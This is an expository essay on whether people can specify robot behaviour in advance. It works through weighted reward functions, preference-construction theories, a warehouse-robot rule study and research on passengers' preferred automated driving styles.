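# Can people state their preferences over robot behaviour before seeing concrete trade-offs?

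## What it would mean to have a preference before comparing

A robot that works among people needs some statement of how it should behave, whether a list of rules, a set of constraints or a formula that scores its behaviour. A statement given before the robot acts is called a specification. Writing one means saying what matters before seeing what the robot will do. Economists, psychologists and roboticists disagree about how far people can do this. They dispute whether people already have preferences when asked or form them while comparing the options.

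The owner of a delivery robot in an office building might tell it to "be quick but keep away from people". That instruction doesn't settle what the robot should do at a crowded corridor, where it can squeeze past people or take a longer route. To choose, it needs to know how many seconds an extra metre of distance from people is worth, and the owner cannot say. The owner may already have a number in mind but never have had to put it into words. Or there may be no number until the owner sees two routes side by side and picks one.

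### Weights as exchange rates

The owner's criteria for comparing the robot's behaviour are speed and distance from people. A robot needs something it can measure, so an engineer replaces each criterion with a feature. The feature for speed could be the time in seconds from start to goal, and the feature for distance could be the smallest distance in metres between the robot and any person along the route. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, such as a route driven from start to goal. A reward function is a formula that scores every trajectory, and engineers build a learning system to make that score as high as possible.

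The usual formula is a weighted sum. With two features f1 and f2, the score of a trajectory x is

u(x) = w1·f1(x) + w2·f2(x)

where the weights w1 and w2 fix how much each feature counts. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use this form for simulated cars and robots, with as many features as the task needs.

Suppose w1 is −0.1 per second and w2 is 0.8 per metre. A direct route takes 60 seconds and passes 1 metre from somebody, so it scores −6.0 + 0.8 = −5.2. A detour takes 70 seconds and stays 2 metres away, so it scores −7.0 + 1.6 = −5.4. The direct route wins because the ratio of the weights, 0.8 to 0.1, makes an extra metre worth eight seconds, and the detour takes ten seconds longer. An owner with w2 = 1.5 would give up to fifteen seconds for a metre and would take the detour. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the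 ratio and every ranking unchanged, which is why Bıyık and colleagues cap the overall size of the weights before they start learning them. The number the owner could not supply is therefore this ratio, in seconds per metre.

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson list what standard models of utility assume about a person. The link between features and value must stay the same over time and across ways of measuring it, have no gaps, and be infinitely precise, so that any amount of one attribute has an exact equivalent in another. The weighted sum also assumes that every extra metre has the same value, so going from 1 metre to 2 is worth the same eight seconds as going from 9 to 10. An engineer can avoid that assumption by choosing a different feature, such as distance capped at three metres, but the formula still needs an exchange rate between whatever features it uses.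 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that many human preferences may be incomplete, because the values behind them have no common measure. A system with a complete ranking may then reliably push towards outcomes on which people have not yet formed a preference.

Real answers also waver, so researchers add a model of noisy choice. The probability that the owner picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

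The scores of the direct route and the detour differ by 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55, close to a coin toss. The overall size of the weights does affect this probability. Weights ten times as large would leave the exchange rate at eight seconds but raise the probability to 0.88, so their size reflects how consistently the owner chooses.

A probability of 0.55 fits two different owners, though. One has a fixed rate of eight seconds but sometimes misjudges a route, while the other has no fixed rate and lands below ten seconds slightly more often than above it, depending on what comes to mind. Asking each of them the same question repeatedly would not tell them apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise this problem for the ratings that companies use to train language models. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, but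 they point out that models of this type do not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording and order of the questions.

### Stable, constructed or discovered

The oldest view is that people have stable preferences and can report them. In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) called it an "article of faith" among people who study judgement that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questioning can bring these out. On this view, elicitation, meaning any procedure for finding out what someone prefers, reveals preferences without changing them. The office owner already has a rate in seconds per metre, and the engineer has to ask the right questions to find it.

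The rival view, which Slovic defends in his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, is that people construct their preferences as they answer instead of reading them off a "master list". For instance, they may rely on the most prominent criterion or ignore small differences. Much of his evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Economists tried hard to explain this finding away.

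People can construct preferences from what they already value or remember. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people derive specific preferences from more basic values. The owner may care quite firmly about punctual deliveries and about colleagues' comfort, yet have no settled view of how much of one to give up for the other. Weber and Johnson hold that people construct preferences from memory. What a person retrieves depends on the question, and retrieval can itself have a lasting effect. In research they review, asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised actual purchases by about a third some months later.

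An intermediate view is that people discover their preferences. The economist Charles Plott named this hypothesis in 1996. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises it as the claim that each person has coherent preferences that unfamiliar tasks obscure, and that people make choices reflecting those preferences once they have enough incentive and experience. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that this protects the assumption of rationality from any evidence, because irrational behaviour can always be taken to show that rationality is still latent. Sugden and his co-workers tested the hypothesis experimentally and found that violations of standard choice theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience. That counts against the hypothesis as a general law, but does not rule out that people discover some preferences, in some domains, in this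 way.

The three positions lead to different expectations about what happens when someone asks again.

| If preferences are… | The same question again | The same options in other words | After experience with the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Same answer, apart from random slips | Same answer | Same answer |
| Constructed | Same answer as long as the same considerations come to mind | Answer can shift, often in a predictable direction | Answers may settle, but where they settle depends on the experience |
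| Discovered | Unsteady at first | Shifts at first | Answers settle on one point, whatever the route to it |

Repetition is the weakest of these tests, because a person who constructs an answer from the same cues will construct the same answer twice. Rewording the question is a stronger test. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to a language model from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30. Most answers therefore stayed similar after rewording and a sizeable minority did not, although the comparison rests on only three pairs of requests. In a second dataset, one person rated an identical exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what in that exchange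 a person could have a preference about. None of the three positions covers the possibility that people sometimes answer only because someone asked.

Tests of experience are the hardest to interpret. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) studied 84 students' preferences among annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the points earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions, and some also heard the sounds. Others chose between pairs in which either one option was plainly worse or each option was better on a different attribute. Everyone then made the same 45 comparisons among ten new sounds. Preferences stabilised fastest in the students who had faced real trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely took this as support for a middle position, in which people construct preferences in a new domain and stabilise them with practice. Someone who thinks people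 discover their preferences could instead argue that the trade-offs revealed a weighting the students already had. Stability is consistent with both interpretations, so deciding between them would require giving two groups different histories and checking whether both arrive at the same exchange rate between attributes.

The difference matters in practice for a robot even if discovery is the right account. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model a person who gets a fixed average reward from each of several options but learns these rewards only by trying the options. The robot sees the person's requests but not the rewards. If the person already knows the best option and requests it most often, the robot will eventually settle on that option by supplying whatever the person has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person is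 still learning, the same policy can leave the pair permanently with a worse option because they never try the better one enough.

### Four ways an advance statement can fail

Suppose the owner watches the delivery robot for a day and objects to what it did. The owner may still have known what they wanted, because an advance statement of a preference can go wrong in four ways, and most of them are compatible with having a definite preference.

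The owner may not have thought of a criterion. For example, the robot may be quick and keep its distance but park across a fire door. In a weighted sum a missing feature has a weight of zero, so blocking the door doesn't lower the robot's score. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, note that engineers typically code features by hand and that a model built on a poor set fails to capture what users prefer. People can also leave out criteria when they teach by demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a user who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close it gets to a person. Usually the owner has just overlooked or forgotten the criterion, and will object to blocking the fire door as soon as someone mentions it, without comparing routes. In other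 cases the owner may find that they have no view even when asked, for example about whether the robot should greet people.

A person may not have settled how much an attribute matters to them. In Hoeffler and Ariely's example, an expectant parent shopping for a first stroller notices that some are heavier than others. He can see that weight matters, but not how much or even which is better, since a heavy stroller may be steadier and a light one easier to steer. A parent who has owned a stroller is sure of both. This failure bears most directly on whether a preference existed, but people can have an exchange rate between attributes without being able to state it, so failing to state one is weak evidence that they have none. A rate that changes with the wording or order of the questions is better evidence.

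The owner may not foresee what a rule will do. Suppose they tell the robot never to come within two metres of anyone, then drop the rule after the robot waits forty minutes at the end of a narrow corridor because people keep walking through it. The weights they give to distance and delay may not have changed, and they would have rejected a forty-minute delay beforehand if someone had described it to them. They failed to predict how the robot would behave in that building. According to *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), many earlier studies of preference learning implicitly assume that users know what the robot is capable of, which excludes this kind of mistake.

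Finally, the owner's words may not specify the behaviour they meant. "Keep away from people" could refer to the closest approach, the average distance, the time spent nearby, or not coming up on someone from behind. The owner meant the last, but the engineer coded the first. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater may be completely consistent in their own reading, so somebody has to find out how people understand the term, because repeating or rewording the question will not expose the problem.

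An unsettled weight can show that a person had no preference before comparing, and a missing criterion sometimes can too, but unforeseen consequences and badly chosen words cannot by themselves. In practice these four problems occur together, and a person who revises a rule after seeing the robot's routes may be responding to any of them.

### Why the robot's designer needs to know

To write a reward function beforehand, an engineer has to set its weights. If the owner already has a stable trade-off rate, the engineer can find it through careful questioning. If the owner has yet to discover it, the engineer should let them try the robot first. If the owner will construct it, the weight depends partly on how the engineer asks. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring constructed preferences is closer to architecture than to archaeology,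 and propose a "building code" for doing it well.

The main alternative is active preference learning, in which the robot shows the person pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair to be informative, and estimates the weights from the person's answers. An owner who picks the 60-second route over the 70-second one probably values a metre at less than ten seconds. If the owner then accepts a detour that takes five seconds longer for the same metre, the rate probably lies between five and ten seconds. This is an efficient way to find the rate if the owner already has one, and researchers generally assume that they do. Merker and colleagues refer to the person's "true preference weights", which are unknown to the robot, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, find the same assumption of stable, internally stored preferences in much of AI research.

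In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot can accompany a query with an explanation of which features it is unsure about and a request to focus on them. In their user study, these explanations improved the estimates of people's reward functions. If people already have fixed weights for the features, a request to focus on the robot's distance to a person helps them ignore distractions. If they form their weights as they answer, the request may also make distance count for more. Further answers will generally narrow the robot's estimate in both cases, so a narrow estimate is not evidence that the robot's owner had those weights before it asked.

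## Traffic rules for a warehouse robot, before and after seeing the routes

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to write rules for a warehouse robot and then, within the same hour, to make up to twenty choices between routes it could take. All but one of them accepted routes that broke their own rules. Wilde and colleagues conclude that people did not know how their rules would affect the robot. If so, they may have had definite preferences all along and only mispredicted what the rules would do. Another possible explanation is that people never meant their rules to be absolute, and nobody had asked them how much delay each rule was worth.

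### Drawing the rules

Participants worked on a map of a simulated facility, adapted from a real one. The map showed loading docks, storage, robot parking and charging, an assembly line, places where people work and take breaks, and an area with heavy pedestrian traffic. The robot's tasks were trips between these areas, for instance from the charging zone to the upper end of the assembly line. The robot had to be able to reach everything except the break rooms and could never cross the assembly line.

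Participants drew three kinds of rule as shapes on the map. A road encourages the robot to travel in one direction and discourages it from going the other way, and a two-way road is a pair of these. An area of avoidance marks where robot traffic is undesired. In a speed-limit zone, the robot has to slow to half its top speed. Participants read in the instructions that the robot could already get around safely without any rules, which were "meant to guide the robot's behavior". They could draw any number of rules, and drew between 10 and 38, with an average of 21. At this stage the interface did not show them how the robot would drive.

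In the next stage, the screen showed two routes for the same trip. It gave each route's duration, listed the prohibitions each route broke, and highlighted them on the map. The participant picked a route and went on to the next pair.

### From a choice to an inequality

The system treats the floor as a network of points joined by short segments, each with a travel time. A rule covers some of these segments and has a weight, which the participant never states. The cost of a path P is

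C(P) = φ(P)·w + t(P)

where t(P) is the travel time in seconds, φ(P) counts how many segments under each rule the path uses, and w is the list of weights. This is the weighted sum from the previous section, except that lower scores are better and a second of travel always counts as one. Every other weight therefore comes out in seconds. Wilde (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, describes a rule's weight as the longest delay the person would accept to have the rule obeyed. Equivalently, it is the smallest saving for which they would let the robot break it.

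Prohibitions have positive weights, while driving along a road in the right direction is rewarded with a negative weight. A two-way road therefore needs four weights, a reward and a penalty for each lane. Wilde and colleagues keep each reward slightly below the travel time of the road's shortest segment. With a larger reward, the robot could keep lowering its cost indefinitely by driving in circles.

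Suppose an avoidance area has weight w, and any route through it uses just one of its segments. On one trip, the robot takes 100 seconds to go round the area and 60 seconds to go through it, and the participant chooses the route through. If people always choose the route with the lower sum of travel time and weight, then w + 60 ≤ 100, so w ≤ 40. On another trip, the way round takes 75 seconds and the way through takes 60. This time the participant sends the robot round, so 75 ≤ w + 60 and w ≥ 15. The two answers together imply that keeping the robot out of this area is worth between 15 and 40 seconds to this person.

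With more rules the arithmetic is the same. A participant who prefers path A to path B has given the inequality

(φ(A) − φ(B))·w ≤ t(B) − t(A)

and the weights that satisfy every inequality so far form the feasible region. With one rule the region is an interval, with two it is a polygon, and with the fifty or so weights that a typical participant's rules could produce it is a solid in as many dimensions. Each answer can cut a piece off. Twenty answers cannot pin down that many weights separately.

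A single answer can also concern several rules at once. If somebody refuses to save 30 seconds on a route that enters an avoidance area and ignores a speed limit, the weights of the two rules add up to at least 30, but either could be close to zero. Some participants commented that they had rejected routes that broke a minor rule together with a major one, although they would have let the robot break the minor rule alone.

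### Choosing the next question, and when to stop

Wilde gives an example with two avoidance areas, weighted w1 and w2. The route that avoids both areas takes 8 units of time, a route through both takes 4, and a route through only the first takes 6. The person prefers the route through both areas to the one that avoids them, so w1 + w2 ≤ 4. They then prefer the route through only the first area to the route through both, so w2 ≥ 2. The remaining possible weights form a triangle, with w1 between 0 and 2 and w2 between 2 and 4. The six-unit route is best, or ties for best, everywhere in this triangle, so no more questions about this trip are needed. A set of weights that all lead to the same route is called an equivalence region. There are finitely many routes, and each clear preference rules out at least one region, so the questioning eventually ends.

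So the system can find the best route without finding the exchange rate. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were evenly distributed, but the errors in the car's behaviour fell into a few clusters. They therefore judge a learning method by the path it finds, since users care how the robot drives, not which weights its planner uses. That is sensible for running a warehouse, but it limits what the method can reveal about preferences. In the two-area example, a person with a fixed w1 of 0.5 would give the same answers as a person whose w1 drifted between 0 and 2 from minute to minute.

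The order of the questions matters for interpreting the results. At the start, the system gives every prohibition a weight so high that no saving could justify breaking it, so the first route for each trip obeys all the rules if possible. The system then plans an alternative using the smallest weights that the answers so far allow, which are zero at the start. If the person has already seen that route, it searches neighbouring corners of the feasible region. It does this for five randomly drawn trips and picks the one where the alternative saves the most time, then presents that alternative alongside the route the person currently prefers for the trip. Other methods pick the question whose answer should be most informative.

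The first few pairs therefore tend to offer large savings for breaking rules, and later pairs offer smaller ones. After the last answer, the system plans with the largest weights that are still feasible, which keeps the rules as strict as the answers allow.

### An answer that fits no weight

Suppose the person who put the avoidance area's weight between 15 and 40 seconds now faces a third, longer trip, which takes 400 seconds going around the area and 350 seconds going through it. They send the robot around, which implies that its weight w must be at least 50 seconds. No weight can be both at least 50 and at most 40, so the feasible region is empty.

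In the study, participants could contradict themselves only across trips, because within one trip the system stops once all the remaining weights lead to the same route. When Wilde and colleagues combined the answers from different trips, they found that for 4 of the 31 participants, no weights were consistent with every answer. They point out that an inaccurate answer can still leave feasible weights, so four is the minimum number of participants who gave inaccurate answers.

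A model with fixed weights can show that one of its assumptions is wrong for this person, but not which one. The person may have clicked on the wrong route. They may have become more protective of the area after watching several routes cross it, in which case the weight has changed. Or they may have a stable preference that the formula cannot express. For example, someone who lets the robot through only when it saves at least a quarter of the trip would accept a saving of 40 seconds on a 100-second trip, but refuse 15 seconds on a 75-second trip and 50 seconds on a 400-second trip. The formula cannot express this rule because it includes only the seconds saved, not the length of the trip.

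In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) avoid the empty region by assuming that answers are noisy and that each agrees with the person's true weights with some probability above one half. Suppose this probability is 0.9 and four ranges are equally likely at the start: below 15, 15 to 40, 40 to 50, and above 50. After the three answers, the ranges from 15 to 40 and above 50 each have a probability of 45%, and the other two have 5% each. One more answer could make one of the two leading ranges more likely than the other, and the system would then in effect treat one of the earlier answers as a mistake. Treating answers as noisy lets the system keep learning but doesn't explain why they conflict. The paper notes that an operator whose preferences vary by weekday would seem erratic if the system had no feature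 for the day of the week.

### What the participants chose

Of the 31 participants, 30 accepted at least one alternative. On average, participants chose the alternative in 44% of queries, and for 62% of the trips they saw, they rejected the original route at some point. The 44% depends heavily on how the system picks its questions. Once a person accepts a faster route, the next alternative for that trip is compared with that route, so refusing it may still leave the robot breaking one of the original rules.

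Wilde and colleagues measured how much the rules slowed the robot by dividing its average trip time under the rules by its average trip time without them. This ratio fell from 1.81 under the original rules to 1.55 under the revised ones, a reduction of 14%. The original rules therefore made trips 81% longer, and the revised rules made them 55% longer. The revisions removed about a third of the delay that people's original rules had imposed. People may have been willing to relax the rules further, because the system uses the strictest weights that fit their answers.

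The robot also became less predictable. A second measure, based on how many reasonable ways the robot could go from each point, rose from 0.88 to 0.91 of its value on a map without rules. Some participants may have drawn roads so that people on the floor would know where to expect the robot. The choice screen listed broken prohibitions and durations, but not predictability.

People who had drawn more rules accepted alternatives for more of their trips, with a rank correlation of 0.51. The study also compared 21 novices with 10 people who had used the system once before. The median initial time ratio was similar in both groups, but some novices wrote rules that slowed the robot far more, and the learning process removed more delay from the novices' rules. The correlation between rules and acceptance was stronger among novices and disappeared among repeat users. Wilde and colleagues infer that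 repeat users better understood what their rules would do. The difference in delay supports this, though the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. The missing correlation is weaker evidence, because with ten people a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant.

### Did people misjudge their own rules?

It is very plausible that they did. With 21 rules on a map, the robot's route depends on how they combine. A one-way road in one corner and an avoidance area in another can together force a long detour, which is hard to work out in one's head. Almost half of the participants said they wanted to change their rules during the comparisons. People with more complex sets of rules also tended to rate their own work lower after comparing routes, although average self-ratings stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the session. Blidaru's *Assessing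 user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks*, which also draws on the pilot study, reports that inexperienced users generally had difficulty writing efficient specifications or assessing their own performance. However, "efficient" here means losing little time compared with a robot that has no rules, so someone who knowingly accepts longer trips to keep robots away from pedestrians would score badly.

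The acceptances are much weaker evidence of misjudgement than Wilde and colleagues suggest. Before the user study, they had tested the method on simulated users whose weights were fixed from the start and who had no expectations about routes that could turn out wrong. Even so, the final route beat the fully obedient one in 57.4% of trials, which shows that people can accept routes that break their rules without having misunderstood anything. This figure is close to the 62% for human users only by coincidence, since it depends on the range from which the simulated weights came. In the same simulations, when weights came from the lowest range, the improvement over the obedient route grew from about 25% with five rules to 38% with twenty. People with many rules may therefore have more to gain from breaking some of them, even if they foresaw every detour.

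The instructions make this alternative more likely. They described roads as encouragement and avoidance areas as places where robots were undesired, and only the speed limits sounded like requirements. But the system began by treating every rule as inviolable. Someone who drew an avoidance area and meant "stay out unless the detour takes more than half a minute" had no way to state the exception. If that person later let the robot through to save 40 seconds, the system recorded a revised specification, even though the person hadn't changed their mind and was only indicating the rule's weight for the first time. Wilde and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for weights at the start, to spare users the burden of specifying them.

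The repeat users' choices fit this explanation too. Novices accepted alternatives only slightly more often than repeat users did. The gap should have been much larger if people accepted violations mainly because the routes surprised them. Experience seems to have helped people avoid the sets of rules with the biggest drawbacks, but it did not make them treat the remaining rules as absolute.

The procedure also limited what participants could express. Every weight started at its strictest value and could only come down. Participants could not add a rule after seeing a route pass too close to the loading docks, or move a badly placed road. Some participants who wanted to change their rules may have wanted stricter ones, but the results could not show this. Wilde and colleagues point out that relaxing a rule can in principle make a trip longer, for example by letting the robot reach a road the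 person wants it to use. But the system looked for trips where relaxing rules would save time, so shorter trips were likely.

The comparison stage also showed people travel times, which they had not seen while drawing. Like the explanations in Merker and colleagues' queries, seeing "100 seconds" next to "60 seconds" may have made time matter more to people who were still forming their weights. The list of broken rules could have had the opposite effect, and the study has no condition without durations to show which effect was larger.

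Wilde and colleagues found that people with the highest initial time ratios improved the most, with a correlation of −0.88 between the initial ratio and the change. This adds very little to the finding that the spread of ratios narrowed, because the change is calculated from the initial ratio. The standard deviation fell from 0.43 to 0.22, and with those two figures the correlation cannot be weaker than −0.86, whatever the relation between people's initial and final ratios. Some narrowing was likely in any case, because the rules could only be loosened, which left the strictest specifications with the most room to improve.

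### Measuring the forecast and the weight separately

To tell an unforeseen consequence from a changed preference, an experimenter would have to ask participants two questions before they see any routes: how long a delay they would accept to have a rule obeyed, and how long a delay they expect the rule to cause on a particular trip. After the comparisons, the experimenter would ask about the acceptable delay again. Suppose an avoidance area actually adds 40 seconds to a trip, and three people all end up letting the robot through.

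| Acceptable delay, asked before | Expected delay | Acceptable delay, asked after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | The person did not foresee the consequence |
| 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | The person never meant the rule to hold on this trip |
| 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | The person's preference changed |

These three people look identical in Wilde and colleagues' data. The second person has reason to draw the area despite foreseeing the delay, because going around it may add only a few seconds on other trips.

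Asking people for an acceptable delay might itself lead them to settle on one, much as asking about computer purchases changed what people bought in research that Weber and Johnson review. A control group that goes straight from drawing to comparing would show whether the extra questions change how often people accept violations. The experimenter could also give everyone the same avoidance area and vary the order of the trips, so that half the participants see large savings first and the rest see small ones first. If the two groups then name different acceptable delays for that area, the comparisons helped to set the weight they were meant to measure.

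## Passengers choosing how an automated car should drive

People in the warehouse study had to turn their wishes into rules for a robot they had never watched. Asking a car to "drive like me" seems easier, because it refers to behaviour that already exists and the passenger doesn't have to name any criteria or weights. Engineers often use a similar approach called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they record people driving and infer a reward function from the recordings. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people prefer a car that drives as they do.

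### Riding in one's own driving

Fifteen students, most of them aged 18 to 24, drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. They later returned as passengers and, on each of four driving tasks, rode in four automated cars: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that replayed another participant's driving, and one that replayed their own. They rated each car for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Nobody told them that one of the cars replayed their own driving.

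In pilot tests, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the equipment, such as a stiff brake that made them stop too early. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the brake and steering, and reduced the side-to-side wobble on the expressway without changing the distances to other cars. They kept the route and the traffic conditions but changed the scenery and the surrounding cars. They also used only some of the original manoeuvres and shuffled the order of the rides.

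To measure defensiveness, the researchers chose driving features for each task. On the expressway these were mainly distances and time gaps to other cars, and at intersections they included the speed on arrival and the top speed in the turn. The researchers put each feature on a common scale across participants, reversed those where a higher number meant more aggressive driving, and averaged them. The average weights every feature within a task equally, which is itself a choice about how much of one feature offsets another. By this measure, 13 of the 15 participants' own driving fell between that of the aggressive car and the defensive one.

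### What the passengers preferred

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall people preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own. The significance test overstates the evidence, because it treats about 60 choices as independent when they came from only 15 people. The other six participants rated their own driving top, or joint top, on all four tasks, so the instruction "drive like me" might have served them quite well. Someone picking one car at random for each task would pick their own all four times once in 256 attempts.

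Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. On each task, between 80% and 93% of people preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at .86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. But between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving, and the style they thought was theirs correlated at only .40 with their actual style. One passenger, riding in a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left more room than they would have.

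The gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred also varied with the task, and Basu and colleagues infer that preferences depend on the driving situation. However, the cars people could choose from also varied with the task. The table gives the cars' defensiveness scores, where a higher score means more defensive driving.

| Task | Aggressive car | Defensive car | Own and preferred style differed significantly |
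|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes behind a slow car, then merge back | −0.77 | −0.22 | No |
| The same, with faster traffic in the other lane | −0.89 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Stop at a light, then turn left | −1.82 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Turn right on green | −1.49 | 0.72 | No |

On the first task the "defensive" car was not very defensive, and several participants had driven more cautiously. A passenger might score 0 for their own driving on every task and always pick the defensive car. They would then appear to want slightly more aggressive driving than their own on the first task and far more defensive driving on the second. Preferences may well depend on the situation, but these differences between tasks are weak evidence that they do.

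### Did people like a style because it seemed to be theirs?

Basu and colleagues' conclusion suggests that people choose the car that matches their image of their own driving. But the passengers rated how similar each car's driving was to their own after riding, in the same interview where they rated how much they would like each car for everyday use. Someone who enjoyed a ride may have decided that they drive that way themselves. That would produce a high correlation between the two ratings even if self-image had no influence on the choice.

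The direction matters to anyone who wants to specify a car's driving style in advance. If self-image comes first, people's descriptions of their own driving before the ride also describe the car they will want, even if they are wrong about how they drive. If liking comes first, those descriptions may be useless. Before the study, Basu and colleagues asked participants to place themselves on a scale from conservative to adventurous, but most chose the middle, so there is little variation to compare with their later choices.

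Other studies suggest that people know some aspects of their own driving but not others. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, recorded 62 people on real roads and found that their questionnaire answers mainly tracked how hard they accelerated and how abruptly the acceleration changed, and did not accurately reflect finer habits such as cutting curves. Classifying drivers by their highest questionnaire score would have labelled 87% of them careful, which did not match their co-drivers' impressions. A driver who asks for a car that drives "like me" may therefore be roughly right about their acceleration but wrong about how they take bends.

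A passenger can sincerely ask a car to "drive like me" and still be asking for the wrong behaviour. Suppose someone follows other cars at a gap of 1.2 seconds, believes the gap is two seconds, and wants two seconds as a passenger. They may have had a settled preference all along and only described it wrongly. Using a recording of their driving would not correct the mistake, because the car would then follow at 1.2 seconds.

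People who drive one way and want to be driven another way don't necessarily have inconsistent preferences. A driver, unlike a passenger, knows when the car is about to brake and can react if the car ahead does something odd. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Since nobody asked the 15 participants beforehand how they wanted the car to drive, the study cannot show whether riding changed their minds. The participants also chose the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

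### Later comparisons with people's own driving

The first simulator did not move, so passengers could not feel the car brake or turn. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used one that did, and looked only at steering. The computer controlled the speed even while participants drove. Thirty-two people aged 21 to 61 completed the study, and ten others dropped out with motion sickness. The simulated car drove participants along a winding rural road in four styles: passive, sporty, centred in the lane, and an exact replay of their own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded.

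The average comfort ratings out of ten were 8.4 for the passive style, 7.9 for the lane-centred style, 7.1 for people's own steering and 5.8 for the sporty style. Only 18% said afterwards that they had clearly recognised their own driving, though another 59% had noticed some overlap. These results, from an older and larger group, support the preference for calmer driving. They are weaker evidence on whether people dislike their own style, because an exact replay includes the driver's mistakes. Half the participants had never driven a simulator before, and a passenger who dislikes a clumsy correction in a bend may still like the line the driver was aiming for.

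Letting people set the automation themselves avoids this problem. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people to drive in a simulator and then define the time gap they wanted an automatic system to keep. They generally wanted a larger gap than they had left themselves, although this depended on their driving style. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people adjust an automated car on a touchscreen while riding in it. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they did, left larger gaps and stayed closer to the centre of the lane. Some of this difference may come from the control software, which can hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings.

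Shah and colleagues go further and describe people's preferences for automated driving as often inversely related to their own driving, which would mean that the boldest drivers tend to choose the most cautious automated styles. Their similarity measure may not support this. If they standardised the manual and automated drives together, a general shift towards caution would make the two look like opposites even if the boldest drivers still chose the boldest automated styles.

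The shift isn't always towards caution either. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, cite an experiment in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred automated driving that was faster than their own. Some older people may drive slowly because they need more time to react, and a car that copied their recorded driving would reproduce that limitation.

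### Showing the wanted style before the ride

Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, came closest to collecting a full statement of preferences in advance. Forty-two Mercedes-Benz employees drove along a German motorway in their usual way, then drove back the way they would want an automated car to drive. Later they rode the same route as passengers in a car that drove defensively, supervised by a safety driver who sometimes took over.

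The researchers scored driving from 0 for very defensive to 1 for very aggressive, using top speed, gaps to the car ahead and time spent over the speed limit. People's usual driving averaged 0.38, and their demonstrations of the style they wanted averaged 0.36, which was not significantly different. So when people had to show in advance what they wanted, they drove much as they usually did. The automated car drove more defensively, averaging 0.18, but after riding in it, 26 of the 42 people included its style among those they would prefer.

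This does not clearly show that people changed their minds after experiencing the automated car. For 23 of the 42, the car drove about as they normally did, so many of those who chose its style may not have changed their preference. People could also select several styles, so choosing the car's style did not mean giving up the one they had demonstrated. And people may be unable to show through their own driving what they would want as passengers, because they feel in control when they drive.

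The comfort ratings suggest the opposite of what Basu and colleagues found. On a scale from −3 to 3, people whose own driving resembled the car's gave it an average of 2.26, while people who drove more aggressively than the car gave it 1.83. Vasile and colleagues take this as support for matching the car's style to the driver's. However, everyone's car drove in the same defensive style, so the ratings don't show how the same person would rate different styles. The more aggressive drivers might have given a car that drove like them an even lower rating.

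### Whether preferences settle with exposure

Most of these preferences come from a single session, and people may want extra caution from a machine they don't yet trust. Peng and colleagues interviewed 27 people over 60 after a 20-minute ride around Delft in a van that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. Many had felt uneasy at first and grew more comfortable during the ride. Participants judged the van's driving against their own. Two said the style they wanted would depend on the trip, such as relaxed on holiday but faster when late for an appointment. A person can hold such a conditional preference firmly, but "drive like me" doesn't express it unless the car also has information about why they are travelling.

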